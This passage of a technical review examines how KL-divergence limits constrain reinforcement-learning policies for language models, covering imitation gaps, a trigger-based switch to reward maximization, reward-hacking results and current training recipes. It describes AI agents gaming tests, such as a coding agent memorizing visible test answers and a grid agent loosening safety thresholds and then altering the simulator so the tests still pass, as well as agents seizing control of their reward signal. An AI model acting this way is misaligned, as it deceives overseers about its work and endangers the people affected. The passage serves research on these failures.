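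The test has clear limits. It compares three finished policies but doesn't train one with the penalty, which might have found a fourth policy with a smaller but safe improvement. The percentages also depend heavily on how the policies were made random, ranging from 0% to 60% in Box Moving. Finally, Opryshko and colleagues were arguing for their own method, which forecasts how learning from each new experience would change the policy and discards the experience if the forecast policy is worse by the agent's current estimates.

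Both studies tested tomato watering, with opposite results. Laidlaw and colleagues' best penalized policy scored 9.17, higher than the policy trained on the true reward, while Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable penalty strength in at most three runs out of ten. One likely reason is that they used different reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues made theirs by training on the true reward and adding 10% random actions, so a much better policy was close to the reference and looked very different from standing in the sprinkler. Opryshko and colleagues' reference had learned in a simplified game, and the policy trained on the true reward may have been much farther from it.

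## Does a learned reference rule out what the people it imitates would never do?

The limits on harm described so far all depend on what the reference does. For a language model, the reference is a trained network, and designers trust it because it imitates people they trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this trust is misplaced, because a policy can stay close to the imitator and still do things that those people would never do.

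### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Let $\tau$ be the behaviour of the trusted people, $\pi_0$ the imitator trained on it, and $\pi$ the optimized policy. Imitation training makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_0)$ small, and a KL penalty or budget keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ small. Cohen and colleagues prove in two lines that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two towns within 10 km of a third are within 20 km of each other.

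For example, the people might never take an action that the imitator takes 0.1% of the time, and the optimized policy might be identical to the imitator. The people's divergence from the imitator is then $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats, and the optimized policy's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the optimized policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action that they never take.

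The divergence is infinite only if the people never take the action. If they took it once in a trillion times, the divergence would be only 0.02 nats. The more practical problem is that a budget can allow more than its designer intends. A policy that takes the action half the time is 13.1 nats from these people but only 2.8 nats from their imitator. A designer who set a budget of 10 nats from the imitator but treated it as a distance from the people would wrongly believe that it excluded this policy.

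The gap comes from the asymmetry of KL divergence. Imitation training averages over what people do, so a model's loss barely rises if it mistakenly gives a little probability to something they never do. The KL penalty averages over what the optimized policy does, which may be that same behaviour.

### Switching in a new situation

The counterexample shows that an imitator could have such gaps, and Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that one kind of very careful imitator must have them. This imitator assigns weights to many hypotheses about how the people choose their actions, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and acts on the weighted average. The theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized version that includes every hypothesis a computer program can express and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each additional bit in its program.

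Suppose a model is learning to imitate the staff who answer a company's email. One hypothesis is that the staff always reply politely and accurately. Another is that they do so until the first email in Icelandic arrives, and from then on do whatever brings the highest reward. Until that email arrives, both hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data favors the first over the second, even though nobody would take the second seriously. The second is at a disadvantage only because it requires a longer program.

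If the added clause takes $\Delta$ bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. One can add the same clause to every other hypothesis, so the altered hypotheses together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. When the Icelandic email arrives, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. No probability ratio between the two can exceed $2^{\Delta}$, and so

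$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\Delta\ln 2\approx 0.69\,\Delta\text{ nats}$$

The switch to maximizing reward adds this divergence only once, however long the policy goes on maximizing reward afterwards. The switch can also come late. Divergence adds up over steps, so a policy that matches the imitator exactly until the Icelandic email arrives can still diverge by the full permitted amount at that moment.

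The clause has to specify the triggering event, the reward function and how close to the maximum reward the policy should get. A fixed amount of code for searching through possible plans adds to the length. None of these lengths depends on how the people behaved, so the bound doesn't either. What the policy then does depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where near-maximal reward is a bad sign, such as an agent that can secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of its reward signal away from people.

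The paper does not calculate $\Delta$ for any real case. A budget of 10 nats is 14.4 bits, or less than two characters of text, which is too short for a search procedure in any ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore doesn't show that 10 nats is enough for such a switch. But a designer who allows 0.01 nats per token over 100,000 tokens has allowed 1,000 nats, which is about 1,443 bits, or 180 characters of code. The argument is therefore more worrying for agents that run for a long time than for chatbots that write one reply.

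Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, so under a limit of 0.01, a policy can put up to 1% of its probability on something the reference never does. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy reward, even if the reference copies the people perfectly. With a perfect copy as the reference, a KL limit would at least rule out anything the people would never do.

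### Why more data helps so slowly

More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations but help very little in new ones, because the amount of data does not appear in the bound. It matters only indirectly, since after a longer history more of the simplest events have already happened, and an event that has never happened therefore takes more bits to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the history gets longer, the length of the simplest description of an event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The event can be as mundane as the step number reaching $2^{30}$, and describing it mostly takes the bits needed to write the exponent. After a billion steps the next power of two is $2^{30}$, and after a trillion it is $2^{40}$. Writing 40 instead of 30 takes roughly 0.4 more bits, so a thousand times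 as much data raises this limit on the penalty for switching by about 0.3 nats. The agent also never has to wait long relative to its history, since the next power of two arrives by the time the history has doubled in length.

This argument applies to an imitator that nobody can build, because Solomonoff induction is not computable. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded. It is reasonable to be suspicious for that reason, but it isn't evidence about any particular network. A language model might extend people's ordinary decency to new situations better than the theorem suggests, or it might behave there in a way no theorem describes.

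### The silent teacher

To test whether a real imitator has similar gaps, Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024 with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open language model. The base model had been trained only to predict text. It served as the reference for an agent playing a teacher in a written conversation, and it also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

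They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but high rewards outweighed it, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a hard budget into the policy. At each token, the network output the fraction of the remaining nats to use, and the program mixed the reference's probabilities with the network's preferred ones in the proportion that used that amount. They trained three agents with a total budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

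The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and many short, empty exchanges fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget for that change and could not reliably keep the student silent, but they used almost their whole budget trying.

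As in the theorem, most of the agents' divergence from the base model came at the start. The first few silent turns added a lot, because the base model predicted that the teacher would speak. After those turns, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little. When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the same limit on total divergence, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the average divergence per token had halved.

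GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. These agents did worse than their reference, but the harm was mild. Cohen and colleagues say only that the student would probably have found the silence condescending.

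It is harder to establish whether the agents did something that people would not do. Cohen and colleagues note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. They conclude that the agents were probably more than 10 nats from real behaviour. But that figure applies to a policy that always falls silent, and the 10-nat agents had only moderate success. Under the event bound, the base rate could be as low as one in 1.9 billion if a 10-nat agent fell silent in half of its conversations, and one in 485 million if a 20-nat agent always did. Nobody measured how often such silence occurs in Mixtral's training text, which may well include transcripts with runs of blank lines after a speaker's name.

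The experiment also did not test one step of the argument, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the theorem, the behaviour after the switch is simple because "maximize this reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for another reason, and it happened to score well. The results support the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator, with little divergence from it, into a simple pattern that the imitator would rarely start by itself. They don't show that the imitator gives extra probability to reward-maximizing behaviour as such.

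Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* under the same title, but nobody appears to have published a replication with a newer model. A reader in the paper's LessWrong discussion compared the result to adversarial examples in image recognition, where an optimizer finds a tiny change to a picture that makes a network misclassify it. If the comparison holds, the silent teacher is another case of an optimizer finding a network's mistakes within a small permitted distance, and the explanation may have little to do with short programs.

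### References fitted to few demonstrations

An imitator can also fail in the opposite way, by predicting with far too little uncertainty in new situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policies were learned from a small number of expert demonstrations, such as 25 of opening a door. Each reference was a neural network that output a normal distribution over movements, with a mean $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for each situation. The standard deviation should be large in situations unlike the demonstrations, because the network has no data on what the expert would do there, but Rudner and colleagues found that it shrank almost to zero.

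For a policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence at one step is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

If the means differ by 0.5 and the policy's standard deviation is 0.1, the divergence is 1.6 nats when $\sigma_0$ is 0.5 and 51 nats when it is 0.05. The penalty is therefore strongest where the reference is least reliable, and it pulls the policy towards what may be a very bad guess.

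To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues changed only the variance of a reference whose average movements achieved 60% of the best possible performance. With smaller variances, the divergence and the training gradients exploded, and the trained policies performed worse or failed completely. Setting a minimum variance prevents infinite penalties, but it still pulls the policy towards the bad guess. Ensembles of separately trained networks did not fully prevent the collapse either.

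A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, did prevent it. In the door task, several references shared the same average movements, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in how they estimated uncertainty. Policies trained with the Gaussian process's estimates succeeded nearly every time, while those trained with the neural networks' estimates never succeeded more than 20% of the time.

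These experiments rewarded completion of the real task, so they show lost performance, not exploitation of a proxy. Rudner and colleagues wanted the reference to become vague away from the demonstrations so that the policy could explore there. But a vague reference permits almost anything with little penalty, which is the danger in Cohen and colleagues' theorem when the proxy is flawed. An overconfident reference does restrict the policy in new situations, but it may hold the policy to an action that no expert would choose.

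### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by letting the imitator decline to choose, an idea from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). That paper's imitator also weights many models of the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, rather than an average. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose. If one kept model gives actions A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 40% and 60%, the imitator takes A 40% of the time, takes B 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%.

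Suppose that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly, and that its prior weight was $w$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that this model then stays among the kept ones forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. As long as it does, the pessimistic imitator $\pi_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Smaller probabilities in the denominator can only increase a log-ratio, so for every policy $\pi$

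$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)\ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

A budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, no policy within the budget can do it. The Icelandic email no longer lets a policy get around this limit, because some of the kept models predict ordinary replies to it, and the imitator uses the lowest probability that any kept model assigns.

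This guarantee has a drawback in every new situation, because the pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to less than one. A policy that always acts must then diverge from the imitator even if it changes nothing else. If the probabilities fall short of one by just 1% at each token, the divergence grows by at least 0.01 nats per token and reaches a 10-nat limit within a 1,000-token reply. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the optimized policy to refuse to act, and people should ideally be available to take over when it does.

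How often people would have to help is uncertain. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite expected sum over all time, so the probability of asking tends to zero. For a choice between two actions, with $w$ at one in a million and $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller, their bound on this sum is about $5\times10^{31}$, which would allow the agent to ask at every step for longer than any agent will run.

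In practice it may be much better. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of her choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. But one of the models was exactly right about the travel agent, as the theory requires. No model will match a real person exactly, and they leave open what happens when the best model is only approximately right. The designer must also choose $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$.

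Nobody knows how to compute anything like this imitator at the scale of a language model, and that is the biggest obstacle. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the plausible models. The experience of Rudner and colleagues gives a reason for this caution, because the members of an ensemble can all be confident in the same unfamiliar situation, and then using the lowest of their probabilities offers little protection.

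Even a perfect version would give up some gains. A commenter on LessWrong objected that people may want an AI to reach "'normal' ends via 'abnormal' means", such as curing malaria through steps that no human researcher would think of. Cohen and colleagues concede that any KL limit that rules out radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a superhuman system. They hope for decently superhuman performance that isn't catastrophic.

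Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, tried to keep the protection in new situations without requiring the agent to stay close to an imitator. Their agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has, by its own estimate, little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. They proved that the agent's own optimizing never brings about an event with a short enough description before a mentor has done so, which means the agent can't use simple unprecedented events to get around the protection.

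Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them, and the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor at almost every step. This can take a very long time. With the schedule in the theorem and rewards that count 1% less at each later step, a mentor would still be acting about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

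## Does the limit hold as optimizers become more capable?

The event bound and the caps on probability ratios hold however capable the optimizer is. Greater capability can still cause more harm within the same limit. A better search gets closer to the worst policy the limit allows, and a reference policy that encodes more information about the world can make that worst policy more harmful.

### Better search and better knowledge

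Suppose the reference policy produces a certain exploit once in a trillion replies, too rarely for an ordinary training run to sample it. An optimizer that could deduce the exploit by reasoning about the reward model could produce it in half of all replies at a distance of 13.1 nats from the reference. A budget of 14 nats would allow this, and weaker optimizers would avoid the exploit only because their search doesn't find it.

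A better-informed reference changes what the limit allows. To do harm, a policy must attempt a harmful plan and succeed. Suppose two references each attempt a harmful plan in one episode out of 1,000. The less informed one succeeds in one attempt out of a million, and the better-informed one succeeds in half.

| | Weak reference | Strong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of successful harm | One in a billion | One in 2,000 |
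| Distance to a policy that always succeeds | 20.7 nats | 7.6 nats |
| Highest probability within 1 nat | 5.9% | 20% |
| Highest probability with best-of-1,000 | 0.0001% | 39% |

The KL limit protects poorly whether or not the reference policy is competent. The cap on ratios protects very well while the reference is incompetent, but loses most of its value once the reference can succeed.

Better knowledge could also make a reference attempt harmful plans less often. The strong reference would have to attempt the plan only once in 500 million episodes to cancel out its greater skill. It is an open question whether pretraining has any such effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in the training text can itself make a model better or worse behaved. It disputes the assumption that pretraining produces a fairly neutral model whose values come from later training.

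Experimental evidence is mixed on how capability affects proxy exploitation. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests combined the same features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps between visible and hidden pass rates. More search did not remove the gap, and the 90th-percentile gap often widened as the search went on. Asked for a compiler, one agent submitted a 2,900-line program that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

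Part of this gap is ordinary incompetence, because a weak programmer's features may fail to work together even if the programmer never tries to game the tests. Longer searches may also have moved the agents further from what they would have written at first, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better search at a fixed distance. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend with model size in one environment, where models exploited the evaluator only above a certain size, once probes also showed that they could reason about what it would accept. Both findings can be true, since greater ability makes real solutions easier to write and exploits easier to spot.

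### Maximizing a fixed objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a very capable agent with no limit on its distance from a reference policy. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is a consequentialist objective, meaning it scores only the outcome and not the actions that led to it. Marklund et al. argue that such an agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward.

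Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid running as well as before, and one that acts at random is unlikely even to get a code change accepted. Suppose the proxy rewards a highly capable agent for fewer outages and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could rule out these two tricks after noticing them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody could list every possible trick in advance.

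Their theorem puts a number on this difficulty. They set a threshold $V$ for catastrophe between two levels of expected true reward. The higher level comes from the best policy that anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or people's preferences. The lower level comes from a capable agent that maximizes a reward function unrelated to those preferences. Let $u$ be this lower level plus half the standard deviation of the true reward there. Let $a$ be the probability with which a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. To keep expected true reward at or above $V$, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

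$$\frac{1}{a}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{u}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-u}\right]$$

If $V$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If $a$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected provide at most 65,000 bits, because each one is a choice between two summaries.

The factor $1/a$ arises because a maximizer aims for whichever attainable outcome the proxy scores highest, and nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs something like a ranked list of a million good outcomes so that the agent can usually reach one. For the electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

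These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. But a short rule such as "no city should lose power for more than an hour" covers many outcomes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the range of results an agent could bring about gives no information about which are good.

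A second theorem allows some generalization. Outcomes are divided into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that $a$ now measures how attainable a whole group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

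But a large group can be much easier to reach than any one of its members. A competent operator can usually keep every city's power on, but could not produce one exact year-long record of sensor readings. If some group is attainable in nearly every environment, $a$ is close to 1 and the theorem gives a minimum of only about 4 bits, though the actual requirement might be far higher. The argument for an astronomical requirement therefore depends on how people's preferences generalize, which the paper mostly leaves to future work.

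### Limited optimization

The theorem doesn't cover a policy trained with a KL penalty, because the penalty scores actions as well as outcomes. For this case, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Their agent chooses a probability for each possible policy to maximize $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a reference. The optimization pressure $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. However few bits the designer provides, there is some proxy and some pressure above zero that give a higher expected true reward than the reference does. This requires only that the policies in the reference's mixture sometimes differ in true value.

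The proof uses a proxy that is almost pure noise, made by multiplying the true reward by a small number $\eta$ and adding independent random errors. As the pressure rises from zero, expected true reward at first rises at the rate

$$\eta\times\text{(average variance of true value among the reference's policies)}$$

The errors cancel on average, which leaves the small contribution of the true reward, so the improvement can be tiny. If a proxy has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true reward under the reference, a small move of $K$ nats raises the expected true reward by about $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. With a correlation of 0.01, moving 0.01 nats raises it by about $0.0014\sigma$.

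*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a railway example in which the same proxy can help under weak optimization and cause a disaster under strong optimization. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which an agent can set in four ways. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent assigns the same values, except that it values the crash at 1.0. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world with no state that people consider perfect, misjudging a single state can be enough for unlimited optimization to end in the worst one.

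One optimizer they consider multiplies each state's starting probability by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the agent's value for the state and $k$ is its optimizing power. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $k=1/\beta$. The table shows what happens if the crash has a starting probability of one in a million and the other three settings are equally likely.

| Optimizing power $k$ | Probability of a crash | Average human value | KL divergence (nats) |
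|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.87 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 127 | 50% | 0.45 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.0006 | 13.8 |

At a power of 50, the agent gets almost all the available value with a small risk of a crash. But the average of its own values rises all the way down the table, so a designer who could see only that average wouldn't know where to stop. Goldilocks' Law proves that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it doesn't identify the right pressure for a proxy that someone already has.

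The theorem's reference policy is also very different from a language model. It is a mixture of uninformed policies, similar to a randomly initialized network controlling a robot, which would probably make the robot fall over and stay down. It is safe because it has almost no chance of carrying out an elaborate plan. A pretrained model, by contrast, already encodes a lot of information about electricity grids, software and people.

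The key step of the proof works for any reference, so slight pressure with the right proxy could improve a pretrained model too. However, a pretrained model isn't as safe a starting point as a random policy. A policy that always makes one particular 100-character change to the grid's safety thresholds would be 460 nats from a reference that types at random on a keyboard with 100 characters, but only 6.9 nats from a coding model that already makes that change in one session out of 1,000.

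### How bad is catastrophic?

In the grid paper, the threshold for catastrophe depends on what a capable agent would achieve by maximizing an unrelated reward. The paper argues only informally that this result would be terrible. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) now consider this kind of definition problematic because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious, and they propose two other points of comparison.

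The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the expected true reward if nobody deploys an agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the expected true reward of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make this precise, they draw the sequence from the distribution with the shortest description in a programming language. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

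$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In the game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that a player has spent a long time building and will keep improving. A very simple distribution fills the world with random blocks or only air, destroying the city. A malicious agent could do worse, for example by building a city of giant spiders for someone with a phobia of them. The orthogonal value therefore represents indifference to what people want, not malice. In a smaller grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that averages 3.9 has undone half of the benefit and is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase is also $\eta$-catastrophic, but only for a very small $\eta$.

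The baseline for harm is a world without the agent, whereas KL bounds compare a policy with its reference. A policy can therefore be worse than an excellent reference but better than no agent, or better than a harmful reference but still catastrophic. Staying close to a reference helps only if the reference is acceptable.

The definition uses an average, so a policy that has a 1% chance of falling to the orthogonal value and otherwise performs at baseline is only 0.01-catastrophic. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of such a fall, the event bound at 10 nats allows a policy that is 0.52-catastrophic.

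### Starting from human-like behaviour

Optimists about language models point to where the models start and how training changes them. *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, begins with an imaginary device that brings about whatever its user specifies. When the user asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building and her body flies out. According to the post, such failures were very common in game-playing programs of the 2010s but are fairly uncommon in language models.

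The post argues that reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and limits how much each update changes the policy. A model that has learned to carry the woman out through the front door will therefore generally not use explosives, even if it predicts a high reward for doing so, unless similar strategies have already worked. The post acknowledges that this makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

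Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) give the optimists some support in *RL's Razor*. They found that, among the many policies that may solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours those closest to the original model in KL divergence. Supervised training on examples from elsewhere can end up arbitrarily far from it.

However, this preference for nearby policies also favours exploits that the model already uses. Suppose a reference solves a task properly in 1% of attempts and passes the checker with an exploit in 0.1%. The closest policy that always passes the checker keeps this ratio, so about 9% of its answers are exploits. If proper solutions fall to 0.001% of attempts on a harder task and exploits stay at 0.1%, the closest passing policy uses exploits 99% of the time. The problem could therefore grow as tasks get harder. The coding results of Zhao and colleagues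 are consistent with this. At the 90th percentile, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a modest part of the variation.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in text versions of simple safety games. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters could already earn proxy reward at the start, so reinforcement learning fixed them on rewarded strategies before they found safer ones. Training widened the gap between the proxy reward and hidden safety objectives, so a strategy's past success is reassuring only if it succeeded for the right reasons.

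One reply to the Alignment Forum post objects that the KL penalty mostly works at the level of sentences. It stops a model from writing gibberish but does little to restrain its long-term plans. A model could write elegant paragraphs of reasoning that lead naturally to cheating.

This objection is partly right, because a limit on total divergence does cap how likely any plan can become. But choosing an unusual plan may take only a few nats of divergence, and every sentence after that can be exactly what the reference would write next. Small divergences at each token also add up over a long chain of reasoning, so a policy can arrive at a very unusual plan without any single sentence looking strange.

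The optimists' case is strongest for models close to human ability. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* is optimistic about language models not much smarter than people, but asks whether the original essay's optimism also covers systems much smarter than the smartest humans. A reference policy that imitates people offers little direct evidence about how such systems would behave.

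### The price in useful performance

The $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound limits gains as well as harm, so a tight limit on $K$ also restrains superhuman performance. Suppose a reference imitates strong chess players and finds the best move half the time. A policy that finds the best move every time for 100 moves is 69 nats from the reference. A policy within 10 nats can raise its average share of best moves from 50% to at most 72%. Much less divergence is needed if only a few decisions matter. If 14 moves decide the game, a policy within 10 nats can get all of them right.

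Rare successes face the same limits as rare disasters. If a reference policy would find a certain proof once in $10^{20}$ attempts, a policy within 10 nats of it can find the proof at most 23% of the time. Best-of-60,000 sampling, which can raise an output's probability at most 60,000-fold, would almost never find it. A KL limit leaves as much room for a disaster as for a breakthrough of the same rarity, and a cap on probability ratios that prevents one also prevents the other. Neither limit distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, so that depends on the proxy, and a capable optimizer is most likely to find the cases that the proxy gets wrong.

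A more capable reference would find the proof more often, which makes the same budget more useful. But if its greater knowledge also makes harmful plans more likely to succeed, the designer needs a tighter limit to get the same protection.

Marklund and colleagues say that how to reduce the risk without giving up capability is an open problem. They suggest that the agent keep learning people's preferences as it works, both from the designer's corrections and by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems about catastrophe don't cover this approach, because the theorems assume that the designer finalizes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

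## Do current training runs stay close to their reference?

Bounds on harm at a given distance are useful only if developers limit the distance or at least measure it. Ziegler and colleagues did both in 2019, but many recent recipes for training reasoning models don't limit the distance from the original model over the whole run. A reasoning model writes a long chain of steps before it answers, and developers train it largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of these recipes have no KL penalty, while others have a very weak one or penalize distance from a reference that developers replace during training.

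### Recipes without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and two universities, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without a KL penalty. The team reasoned that ordinary RLHF should adjust a model without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns long reasoning can move far away, so the restriction is unnecessary. Dropping the penalty is safe only if the reward stays accurate far from the reference. The team tried to ensure this by using a rule instead of a learned reward model, which they considered prone to reward hacking. The rule gives +1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise, and the team converted the answers to integers to make checking reliable.

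*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, gives a more practical reason. Under the algorithm GRPO, "the policy diverges substantially regardless", and Mistral did not think the penalty justified the computation needed to run the reference. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), two H100 processors didn't have enough memory to hold both the policy and the reference. *UloRL* (2025) removes the penalty, as DAPO does, and *DeepTool* (2026) sets its coefficient to zero. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removal as common practice and reports that it caused neither overoptimization nor instability.

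These recipes still clip each update, but several also loosened the clipping. DAPO raised the upper limit $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.28 so that rare tokens could become common faster, and Magistral used values between 0.26 and 0.28. At 0.28, an action with a probability of one in a million can reach 50% after 54 rounds of sampling, compared with 72 at 0.2. The higher limit helps a model discover unusual reasoning steps, but it also lets any rare exploit found during training become common faster.

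### Weak penalties and moving references

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard penalty of that size guarantees only that a policy is within 1,000 nats of its reference if it has a higher penalized reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training with verifiable rewards and uses 1 as a stress test. Even 0.04 is weak against a rare exploit. Suppose a model can never solve a certain problem, but the checker accepts one in a billion of its wrong answers. With a coefficient of 0.04, the policy that maximizes penalized reward gives an accepted wrong answer about 99% of the time. With a coefficient of 1, it does so about three times in a billion.

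DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps, so it went through 26 references. DeepSeek says that a policy can diverge significantly from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration with stability. DeepSeek also put the penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Subtracting it penalizes the total divergence of a reply, which may discourage long reasoning. But the total divergence limits how much more likely a harmful reply can become.

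*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that when the reference stays fixed, the penalty increasingly dominates the loss and the updates shrink. The remedy was to copy a recent policy into the reference from time to time and restart the optimizer. The paper also argues that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and that a penalty can still improve stability and keep outputs varied.

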